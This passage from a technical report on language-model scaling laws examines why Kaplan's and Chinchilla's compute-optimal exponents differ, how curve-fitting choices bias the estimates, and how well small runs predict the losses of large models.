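Early stopping was discovered only because outsiders could recover the data. Most scaling-law papers would give them much less to work with. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and counted how many reported what a reader would need to repeat the analysis.

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
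| Definition of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Losses, other scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Fifteen of the surveyed papers didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. The Chinchilla paper was fairly open by comparison. It stated its optimiser, penalty and starting values, but didn't mention the averaging that turned out to matter.

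Li and colleagues tested how much such details matter by refitting the Chinchilla formula many times, changing one choice at a time. They used three datasets: the 245 recovered runs, a published set of models with 5 to 901 million parameters, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The optimiser's starting values had a large effect on the fit. The Chinchilla procedure runs the optimiser from each of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. On the recovered runs, this gave the lowest penalty of the methods tested. Starting from the published Chinchilla values instead gave a fit almost identical to the published one. The optimiser had stayed close to where it began, as would happen if it stopped too early or settled in a local minimum, a point better than those around it but not the best overall. On the published set, four of the five ways of choosing starting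 points agreed. On Li and colleagues' own models, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's. Agreement with a well-known result is therefore weak evidence that a fit has converged.

Li and colleagues compared squared errors, absolute errors, the Huber loss on plain residuals and the Huber loss on log residuals. The choice of penalty affected the fitted laws somewhat less than many other choices did, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely, and no penalty pushed the results consistently in one direction across the datasets. The comparison on the recovered runs is hard to interpret because that dataset includes the five extreme runs, which influence the fit far more under squared errors than under the other penalties.

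They also compared several optimisers and settings on the recovered runs and on their own models. These included a looser stopping tolerance, exact instead of estimated gradients, and a search over a fine grid with no optimiser. Many converged to similar solutions, but the exceptions followed no obvious pattern, so a researcher who tried only one optimiser could not tell whether it was an exception.

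The choice of runs could also determine the estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters. For compute budgets above 10²² FLOPs, Li and colleagues estimated a best ratio below 18 when they fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they fitted only runs with at least 22. Leaving out their largest models also shifted the ratio substantially. Researchers who train models only near the ratio they expect to be best can therefore get results that seem to confirm their expectation.

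## Retraining experiments on why the two papers disagreed

The refits above all use losses that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, so they can't explain why Kaplan and colleagues' runs led to a different recommendation. The best model size grows as C^0.73 in Kaplan's law and as about C^0.50 in Chinchilla's. To see the difference, suppose the best model at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

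| Increase in compute | Exponent | Best model size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.73 | 5.4 billion | 37 billion |
| 10 times | 0.50 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion |
| 1,000 times | 0.73 | 155 billion | 129 billion |
| 1,000 times | 0.50 | 32 billion | 632 billion |

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the disagreement on the length of Kaplan's learning-rate schedules. They also pointed to the small size of most of Kaplan's models and a slight bend in the compute frontier. They showed that a schedule much longer than the training run raises the loss, but not that it changes how fast the best model size grows with compute. In 2024, two groups tested the schedule explanation and found others that fit better.

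### Reproducing Kaplan's result and correcting it step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first copied the main features of Kaplan's setup and then corrected them one by one. They analysed over 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The datasets were OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's text, and RefinedWeb, a much larger collection of web pages.

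Their method resembles Approach 2. At each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they plotted loss against model size and found the minimum by interpolation instead of fitting a parabola. They then fitted a power law through the minima, giving more weight to the budgets where they could find the minimum more precisely.

| Setting | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
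|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setting | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row drops the matched decay. The exponents in the first row are well above 0.73 but close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before correcting compute for batch size.

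**The last layer.** A language model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the embedding table at the input but uses far more compute, because the model multiplies by the whole layer for each token and looks up only one row of the table. Kaplan and colleagues left both the layer and the table out of their counts. Porian and colleagues suggest they did so because Kaplan's models used the same parameters for both.

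The last layer holds 94% of the counted parameters in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8% in their largest. Omitting it therefore understates the smallest model's compute by a factor of 16 but the largest model's by only 9%. Small models then seem to have fewer parameters and use less compute than they do, so the apparent best model size starts too low and rises too fast as compute grows.

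**Warmup.** Kaplan's warmup of 3,000 steps took 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. At Porian and colleagues' lowest budget, even the smallest model processes only about 400 million tokens, so its training ends a quarter of the way through warmup, and larger models get even less far. The long warmup favours small models at low budgets, because they can process enough tokens to finish it. Once the budget lets larger models finish it too, the apparent best size rises quickly.

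Kaplan and colleagues left the warmup steps out of their learning-curve formula, but that doesn't remove the problem, because a model that has just finished warming up has still used 1.57 billion tokens' worth of compute at a low learning rate.

Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. This makes the warmup about 300 times shorter for the smallest model but only about 43% shorter for the largest. They tested the rule on a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups from half to four times the recommended length gave losses within 0.014 nats of one another. A warmup 16 times the recommended length, close to Kaplan's, gave a loss 0.054 nats higher than the recommended warmup did.

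**Learning-rate decay.** To test Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, Porian and colleagues trained separate models for every budget, each with a cosine schedule that ended at its last token. The exponent fell by only 0.03. In Kaplan's setting, the learning rate had hardly decayed. The best runs at these budgets used at most 10 billion tokens, and a 131-billion-token schedule lowers the learning rate by less than 1.5% over that span.

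The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because its exponent is about 0.5 with a constant learning rate after warmup. Matched decay did lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right that it makes better models. But if decay lowers the loss by a similar amount for every model size at a given budget, the loss is still lowest at about the same model size.

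If Hoffmann and colleagues meant "learning rate schedule" to include warmup, their explanation was partly right. However, Porian and colleagues point out that the supporting experiment in the Chinchilla paper varied only the decay.

**Optimiser settings.** Kaplan's batch of 524,288 tokens was too large for small models, which reached their compute budget after a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues ran 642 short training runs to find the best batch size and learning rate for models of up to 221 million parameters, then extended the trends to larger ones. They trained their smallest model with a batch of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013, and their largest with a batch of 1.3 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0024. For small batches they also raised β₂, which controls how much the AdamW optimiser smooths its estimate of the size of recent gradients.

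With these settings, the law fitted to RefinedWeb predicts a best model size for Chinchilla's compute that is within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. That is an extrapolation by a factor of about 23,000 in compute.

Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which could have biased the exponent toward Chinchilla's value. To check, they used the losses recorded during the tuning runs to estimate what ideal settings at other ratios would have given. The exponent changed by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. This eases the concern, but it is an estimate rather than a new set of runs, and it covers only models of up to about 220 million parameters.

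Tuning helps explain the gap between exponents of 0.88 and 0.50, but perhaps not the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the uncounted last layer, they got an exponent of 0.72. This suggests that Kaplan's batch-size correction already had roughly the same effect as tuning, and that the warmup and last-layer errors account for most of the remaining gap.

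### Simulating Kaplan's study with the Chinchilla formula

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song reached a simpler explanation, mostly without training models. They asked what exponent Hoffmann and colleagues would have found with models of Kaplan's sizes and without counting the embedding parameters.

They first needed a relation between the two ways of counting. If a model's width and depth grow in proportion, its non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. The table therefore grows as the cube root of N, the non-embedding count. Fitting this relation to the Chinchilla models gave

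N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3).

They put this total into the model-size term of the Chinchilla formula but kept counting compute as 6ND, where N excludes embeddings. The compute-optimal N is then no longer a power law in compute.

The table below applies their relation to a small and a large model, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The last two rows give the amount of training data at which each model is the best size for its compute budget.

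| Quantity | Small model | Large model | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedding parameters | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Embedding parameters | 4.7 million | 47 million | 10 |
| Total parameters | 5.7 million | 1.05 billion | 182 |
| Best training tokens, all parameters counted | 170 million | 23.7 billion | 141 |
| Best training tokens, embeddings left out | 1.5 billion | 25.8 billion | 17 |

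Embeddings make up 83% of the small model and 4.5% of the large one. When they are left out, training the small model appears to take about a sixth of the compute per token that it really does, so training it for much longer seems worthwhile. Leaving them out hardly changes the best amount of data for the large model.

The exponent is the logarithm of the growth in model size divided by the logarithm of the growth in compute. Compute growth is the growth in model size multiplied by the growth in data. The same formula and constants give an exponent of ln 182 / ln (182 × 141), or 0.51, when all parameters are counted, and ln 1,000 / ln (1,000 × 17), or 0.71, when embeddings are left out.

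The distortion depends on scale. The same formula gives a local exponent (the slope of the curve at one point) of 0.96 at 1 million non-embedding parameters, 0.85 at 10 million, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion. Any single exponent fitted across this range is a compromise between these values.

To imitate Kaplan's study as a whole, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. They fitted a power law to the sizes of the models with the lowest loss at each compute value, as in Approach 1. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants. The same simulation roughly reproduced Kaplan's law for loss against compute. When they fitted the simulated losses without a constant for irreducible loss, they got exponents of 0.069 and 0.066, compared with Kaplan's uncorrected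 0.057.

As a check, they trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. They also compared learning-rate schedules:

| Learning rate | Exponent, all parameters counted |
|---|---|
| Same for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best for each model, one cosine schedule | 0.46 |
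| Best for each model, six cosine schedules of different lengths | 0.49 |

Moving from Kaplan's single schedule to Chinchilla's several schedules raised the exponent slightly, but it should have fallen if Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation were right. Using one learning rate for every model made a larger difference, which agrees with Porian and colleagues' finding that tuning matters. But these models were tiny and had a context of only 16 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own.

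### Why a robust penalty can't be relied on to remove these errors

All these errors shrink as models and budgets grow. The last layer and the embeddings become a negligible share of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimiser settings. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low budgets but made little difference at high ones. A reduction of 0.5 nats is 25 times the seed noise in Kaplan's runs.

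Even a robust penalty like the Huber loss can fail to discount errors this large. It reduces a run's influence only when the run is far from the fitted curve, and an error that changes smoothly with scale can tilt the curve without leaving any run far from it.

For example, suppose the best model size grows as C^0.5, but errors make it look like one-eighth of its true value at the lowest of four compute budgets, one-quarter at the second, and half at the third, with no error at the highest.

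| Compute, relative to the lowest budget | True best size | Apparent best size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 1 million |
| 10 | 25 million | 6.3 million |
| 100 | 80 million | 40 million |
| 1,000 | 253 million | 253 million |

The apparent sizes lie on a straight line on log-log axes, with an exponent of 0.80. The residuals are zero apart from rounding, so least squares and the Huber loss give the same wrong answer.

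Something close to this happened in the real experiments. On RefinedWeb, the power law for best model size had an R² of 0.999 in Kaplan's setting and 0.997 after all the corrections, so the uncorrected runs gave the wrong exponent with a slightly better fit. The problem was also hard to see in the plot of loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made the losses too high, while the missing last layer made the compute too low. These two errors nearly cancelled, so the first and last loss curves in Porian and colleagues' series almost overlap.

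Changing the fitting method doesn't solve the problem. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained models whose units output only zeros and ones. They counted each run's parameters in three ways and estimated the exponent with both Approach 2 and Approach 3.

| Parameters counted | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input embeddings nor last layer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
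| Last layer, but not input embeddings | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The two approaches nearly agree within each row, so their agreement doesn't show that the count is right. Saunders and colleagues had only 19 runs at four budgets, and leaving out one budget at a time gave exponents for the full count between 0.53 and 0.62. The difference between the first and last rows is larger than that range.

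A robust penalty could still help if most of the runs were large enough to avoid these errors and the small runs lay clearly off the curve. But in Kaplan's study, the small runs provided much of the evidence for the trend. Correcting the measurement or training of those runs addresses the cause directly. Dropping the smallest runs would also reduce the bias, but it would leave a shorter range to fit.

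### Where the two explanations differ

Both groups agree that the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters was a major cause and that learning-rate decay was not. They disagree about how much the count explains. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, and their simulation accounts for the whole gap between the exponents 0.50 and 0.73. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.16, out of a total fall of about 0.34.

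The disagreement arises partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain an exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began with the uncorrected 0.88. How much each correction changes the exponent also depends on the order of the corrections, so the table of exponents does not uniquely determine how much of the gap each one explains.

The simulation and the retraining experiments still conflict. If leaving out embeddings is enough to raise the exponent to between 0.74 and 0.78, adding a long warmup should raise it further. Yet Porian and colleagues got only 0.72 with tuned settings and both errors present. They restored the two errors together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributes. The simulation might also overstate the effect of leaving out embeddings, since it assumes that the Chinchilla formula holds for models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters,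 far smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

Porian and colleagues have the better evidence on warmup. Their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and roughly matched Kaplan's in scale. Pearce and Song also didn't test warmup separately. They describe the two sets of findings as complementary.

Later work supports the view that counting embedding parameters matters, but it hasn't settled how much of the disagreement each cause explains. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models with two layers and a context of 100 tokens. The best model size grew as C^0.742 when they excluded embeddings, while model size and data grew at nearly the same rate when they included them. They got both results without changing the learning-rate schedule. However, their exponents for size and data without embeddings add up to 1.13 when the sum should be about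 1, so the close match with Kaplan's 0.73 may be partly luck. They also suggest that schedules and other causes may matter more in deeper models.

The best warmup length now appears to depend on the peak learning rate. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, varied warmup and peak learning rate together in models with 60 to 350 million parameters. The best runs had high learning rates and spent 23% to 39% of their 128,000 steps warming up. With low learning rates, little or no warmup was enough. Limiting the warmup to 1,000 steps also changed which learning rate looked best.

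Topollai and Choromanska didn't estimate how the best model size grows with compute, so their results don't contradict Porian and colleagues' exponent of 0.50. Their results do make it harder to separate the effect of warmup from that of tuning, because the best value of each setting depends on the other. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists counting, warmup and tuning as the three causes, but it takes this list from Porian and colleagues and adds no new test of how much of the disagreement each one explains.

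Kaplan's data are not public, so Bryant and Liu instead used 238 loss measurements from Porian and colleagues' experiments, choosing those made with the long warmup and Kaplan's decay schedule.

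## Tests on simulated data and searches for every good fit

With real runs, nobody knows the true scaling law. If a fit gives the wrong model size, the cause could be noise, poor training, an unsuitable formula or the fitting method. A simulation can separate these causes. The researcher chooses a law, calculates the losses it implies and fits a curve to them. If the losses contain no noise and the fit still gives the wrong answer, the fitting method is the cause.

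### Parabolas fitted to noise-free losses

Czech and colleagues tested Approach 2 in this way. They simulated five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs with 15 model sizes at each, fitted a parabola to each budget's losses, and drew a power law through the minima. They then extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOPs. Their first law had equal exponents:

L = 1.69 + 400 / N^0.31 + 400 / D^0.31.

With the model sizes at each budget centred on the true best size, Approach 2 gave the correct answer of 408.2 billion tokens.

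With the rounded Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, Approach 2 underestimated the best amount of data. When the model sizes ranged from an eighth of the best size to eight times it, Approach 2 gave 3.92 trillion tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs, compared with the true value of 4.04 trillion. The growth exponent was still correct, but every estimate was off by the same factor.

The reason is that the valley in an IsoFLOP profile isn't a parabola. Let w be the natural log of a model's size divided by the best size for its budget. If K is the value that αA/N^α and βB/D^β share at the optimum, the loss along the profile is

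constant + K × [(α + β)w²/2 − (α² − β²)w³/6 + …].

The squared term is a parabola with its minimum in the right place. The cubed term makes the loss curve lopsided, and it vanishes only if the exponents are equal. In the Chinchilla law α is larger, so loss rises more slowly above the optimal model size than below it. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one has its minimum at a larger model size than the true optimum.

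For 15 evenly spaced sizes between 1/k and k times the best one, the minimum moves by roughly

0.114 × (α − β) × (ln k)²

on the natural log scale. With k = 8 and the Chinchilla exponents, that is 0.03, which matches the 2.9% shortfall in tokens. The shift doesn't depend on compute, which is why the exponent survives. It does grow quickly with the width of the grid, because the cubed term matters more further from the minimum. Going from k = 2 to k = 16 makes it 16 times as large.

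### Model sizes centred in the wrong place

Real grids are usually off-centre because researchers don't know the best model size at each budget in advance. Czech and colleagues simulated this by centring each grid on models a third of the best size, trained on three times the best amount of data. The estimates were then wrong even when the exponents were equal. The loss curve bends more sharply on its sides than at the bottom, so a parabola fitted mostly to one side puts the minimum too close to the sampled models.

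If the grid is off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected. But in another simulation, the grid was correctly centred at the lowest budget and off by a factor of three at the highest. The error then grew with compute and changed the exponent, so it kept growing in the extrapolation.

The table gives the errors Czech and colleagues found in estimates of the best amount of data at 10²⁴ FLOPs. The "very unequal" law has α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, so α/β is 3, near the top of the published range.

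| Law | Centre of the grid | Sizes within 2× | Within 8× | Within 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exponents | Correct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinchilla | Correct | −0.3% | −2.9% | −5.1% |
| Very unequal | Correct | −1.7% | −13.9% | −23.1% |
| Equal exponents | Off by 3× | +4.0% | +2.6% | +1.5% |
| Chinchilla | Off by 3× | +7.1% | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| Very unequal | Off by 3× | +19.2% | +7.0% | −2.4% |
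| Equal exponents | Drifts to 3× | +6.1% | +3.7% | +1.7% |
| Chinchilla | Drifts to 3× | +11.6% | +6.9% | +3.1% |
| Very unequal | Drifts to 3× | +34.6% | +23.0% | +14.0% |

A wide grid reduces the error from poor centring but increases the error from unequal exponents, so no width avoids both errors. The fifth row shows only 0.2% because the two errors happen to cancel there.

Most of these errors would waste little compute. By the expansion above, missing the best size by w on the log scale wastes about (α + β)w²/2 of the compute, as a fraction. A 3% error wastes 0.03%, and even the 35% error in the last row wastes less than 3%. The bias wastes a lot of compute only when it is much larger than in these noise-free simulations.

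### The Llama 3 estimate

It may have been that large in one well-known case. Meta used Approach 2 to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off a figure in Meta's report and fitted them with both Approach 2 and Approach 3. Their Approach 2 fit matched Meta's published data exponent of 0.537.

At the model's training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, Approach 2 gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than Approach 3's, and a correspondingly smaller model. If Approach 3 is right, using Approach 2's values wastes 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

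This comparison is between two fits, and nobody knows the true optimum at a budget 3,800 times the largest one in the fitted data. The simulated bias is too small to explain the gap. Czech and colleagues generated losses from their fitted Llama 3 law, which has nearly equal exponents, and let the grid drift to three times the best amount of data. The waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000.

Filtering the real runs gives better evidence. Czech and colleagues removed points that lay far to one side of a profile's minimum and dropped budgets whose profiles had no clear curvature. The Approach 2 answer then moved almost all the way to the Approach 3 answer, which they had fitted to the unfiltered runs. This suggests that the placement of the runs distorted the Approach 2 fit and that Approach 3 was less sensitive to it. On the Chinchilla data, the same filters cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%,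 so the two approaches still disagreed noticeably.

Text models tend to have fairly equal exponents. The exponents are less equal in two published laws, one for audio with text and one for several kinds of media. For these laws, the same simulated drift wasted 8% and 10% of the budget, respectively.

### Variable projection

Approach 3 avoids the parabola, but it has to find five numbers at once, and stopping that search too early made the original Chinchilla fit inaccurate. Czech and colleagues propose an easier search called variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the Chinchilla formula is a weighted sum of known quantities, so linear regression gives the best E, A and B directly. The computer therefore searches only over pairs of α and β. A 32 by 32 grid of pairs takes 1,024 trials, which would allow only four values of each number in a search over all five.

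The reduced search is also numerically much easier. For noise-free data from the very unequal law, the penalty in the two-number search curves about 11 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, compared with about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times in the five-number search. The flattest directions in the five-number search are almost entirely changes in A and B, so an optimiser can make all its visible progress on the exponents and stop before A and B have converged.

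Czech and colleagues tested how noise affects the methods by running 9,216 fits to simulated data with each one. They used the very unequal law, a drifting grid, two to four budgets, and 4 to 32 models per budget. The true exponent for model size was 0.25.

| Method | Largest error in the exponent |
|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Approach 3, one random starting point | 296% |
| Approach 3, grid of starting points, squared errors | 74% |
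| Approach 3, grid of starting points, squared log errors | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

The fourth method also searched over the logarithms of E, A and B, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, which keeps all three positive. Its typical accuracy was about the same as that of variable projection. The new method's main advantages are therefore that it is simpler and fails badly less often.

These conditions were harsh, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2 nats, compared with about 0.01 to 0.05 in the real experiments that Czech and colleagues examined. In a gentler test with realistic noise, equal exponents and perfect centring, Approach 2 had no bias, but its estimates had about eight times the variance of those of the other methods, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs to be as precise.

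### Noise and outliers in the simulations

None of these simulations included outliers. The noise followed a normal distribution with the same spread at every budget. Squared error is the ideal penalty for that kind of noise, so the results can't show whether the Huber loss is worth using. The simulations also assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct.

Czech and colleagues checked the assumption of equal noise against six real sets of runs, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3. In most sets, they found no strong evidence that the scatter around the fitted curve differed between compute budgets, which counts against the idea that low-compute runs are simply noisier. But they had already removed outliers and adjusted each budget separately for errors in its compute. That adjustment would hide a curve that sits too high or too low at a whole budget, so a formula that is wrong at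 small scale could still pass this check of scatter.

One of their filters looked for individual outliers by comparing each run with a flexible curve drawn through the other runs at the same budget. It flagged 28 runs across the six sets, all at the ends of their profiles, among the largest or smallest models for their budget. The five extreme Chinchilla runs were similarly unbalanced, with very little data per parameter. Part of the pattern may come from the test, since predicting a run at the end of a profile means extending the curve beyond the other runs.

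Czech and colleagues compared two penalties on real data by fitting 217 Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOPs, once with squared errors and once with a Huber loss.

| | Squared errors | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.905 | 1.827 |
| Exponent for model size with compute | 0.567 | 0.557 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Best model size at Gopher's budget | 125 billion | 117 billion |

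The last two rows are calculated from the fitted constants. The penalty changed the loss floor by 0.08 nats but the best model size by only 7%. Both sizes are far above the 72 billion parameters from Besiroglu and colleagues' main refit and close to the 123 billion they get when they include the five extreme runs. The 217 runs therefore probably include those five, and the Huber loss did little to reduce their effect.

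### A search that can rule fits out

Variable projection relies on squared errors, so it doesn't carry over directly to the Huber loss on log residuals that most papers use. Mlodozeniec and Frei say log residuals gave them better extrapolations, but they give no figures. The standard way to minimise this Huber loss is still to run an optimiser from many starting points, which can't show how much better an undiscovered fit might be.

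Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced it with branch and bound, a search that divides all the possible fits into regions and proves that most regions can't contain the best one.

For a law with one input, the new coordinates replace A with H, the size of the power-law term at the smallest run, and the exponent with r, the fraction of that term that remains each time the scale grows by a fixed ratio. The law becomes E + H × r^s, where s measures how far a run is above the smallest one. In this form, raising E, H or r never lowers any run's predicted loss.

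A box is a range for each of the three numbers. In the new coordinates, the corner where all three are lowest gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest. If a run's observed loss lies outside the interval between these two predictions, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. The sum of the penalties for these minimum misses is a lower bound on the total penalty of any fit in the box.

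The search discards a box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along its widest side and calculates tighter bounds for the halves. It always splits the box with the lowest bound next, and stops once the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of that bound.

The four invented runs from the start of this report, which have a true floor of 1.5 nats, show how a box of parameter ranges fails. One such box contains all the curves with E between 1.7 and 1.9, H between 1.9 and 2.1, and a factor between 0.70 and 0.75 for each tenfold increase in compute.

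| Run | Observed loss | Lowest prediction in the box | Smallest possible log residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 3.03 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 2.35 | 0.062 |

With the usual Huber threshold of 0.001, the penalties for these misses add up to about 100 times the penalty of the true curve, so four short calculations rule out all of the infinitely many curves in the box.

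The same method applies to the Chinchilla formula, which has two power-law terms and therefore five unknowns. The guarantee covers only the starting box, which Mlodozeniec and Frei made large enough to contain the usual range of starting points. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### Fits that agree on the runs and disagree beyond them

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the search to four published sets of runs.

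| Set | Runs | Largest compute in the fit (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, recovered from the paper | 123 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3, recovered from the report | 133 | 10²² |
| Apple, trained on a public web dataset | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

The standard fits mentioned earlier, with penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum, each used 3,125 starting points. More starting points usually helped, but on Llama 3 a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

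They then looked for other fits with a penalty no higher than the standard fit's, and picked the two with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. They kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. By the paper's own criterion, there is no reason to prefer the standard fit to either of them.

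Loss falls slowly at this scale, so a small difference in loss between two curves corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law, the loss at 9 × 10²³ FLOPs is 1.96 nats. Using 14 times as much compute lowers it by only 0.05 nats, and using 146 times as much lowers it by 0.09. The spread is therefore a serious problem for estimating the compute needed to reach a given loss, but a milder one for predicting the loss from a given amount of compute. It doesn't directly measure uncertainty about the best model size, because the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed.

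Part of the spread also comes from poor optimisation. Where the standard fit is well above the minimum, the comparison includes fits that a better search would rule out. But Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme fits with an ordinary local search, so the full range is at least as wide as the one they found. They did not have enough computing power to prove its exact limits for five-parameter laws at such small tolerances.

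One test used a simulated set of ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, designed so that several curves would fit well. The losses came from a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through, with 2% noise added. Two fits of a single power law plus a constant had penalties within 0.12% of each other. Because this curve has only three fitted numbers, the search could prove limits on the penalty, and it showed that both fits were within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the set, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed for the same loss. Better optimisation can't resolve this disagreement, because both fits already have nearly the lowest possible penalty.

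### Why these ranges are not confidence intervals

Mlodozeniec and Frei's ranges contain the predictions of every fit whose penalty is below a cutoff, or as many of them as the search could find. The ranges have no stated probability of containing the true value. The cutoff is a choice, such as 1% above the minimum penalty, and isn't derived from the noise in the runs. Each run has a single random seed, and the method treats the run's loss as exact.

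The range of near-best fits can differ greatly from a confidence interval, as fitting a single constant by least squares shows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the constants whose penalty is within 1% of the lowest lie within 0.1 of the mean, however many runs there are. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 either side of the mean with ten runs and 0.1 with 400. The range of near-best fits can therefore badly understate the statistical uncertainty when there are few runs, and can overstate it when there are thousands.

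Both kinds of range assume that the formula is correct. In the simulated case, the search proved that every fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, but the law that generated the data gives 0.045. That law has no floor, but its slope becomes shallower partway through, and the fitted curves match the bend by levelling off towards a constant.

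## How well small runs have predicted large ones

Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that near-best fits can agree on the runs they were fitted to and disagree far beyond them. To measure how far off real forecasts are, researchers fit a law to small models, predict the loss of a large one, and compare the prediction with the loss the large model reached.

### Predicting the largest model in each family

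*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) tested how well small models predict the loss of large ones, using models that other groups had already trained. Choshen and colleagues collected training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo and Bloom. Models in a family share an architecture and a training text and differ only in size and number of tokens. For each family, they held back the largest model and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others. They then averaged the relative error of the predictions over the largest model's later checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws.

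Their best prediction error was typically about 4%. They consider this close to the limit, because in published work, retraining the same architecture with a different random seed has changed the loss by up to 3.5%. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a much smaller variation of 0.02 nats, which is 0.8% at a loss of 2.5. The limit therefore probably varies between model families, and in one case described below the error was under 1%.

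To judge whether an error of 4% is small enough, Choshen and colleagues looked at the effects that researchers had reported for changes to models and data. They found no widely adopted change with an effect below 4%. Removing duplicate text from Pythia's training data lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered it by about 4%. Two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained before and after fixes to the code, differed by 40%, so even a law with an error of 20% could be used to distinguish them.

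The laws were also more accurate than a simple forecast that the large model will do no better than the best small one. That forecast has an average error of 18%.

However, a small relative error in the total loss can correspond to a large error in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies that lowering the loss by 4% from its level at 9 × 10²³ FLOPs would take about 80 times as much compute. A law with a 4% error can therefore help to choose between two datasets and still be nearly useless for estimating how much compute a target loss requires.

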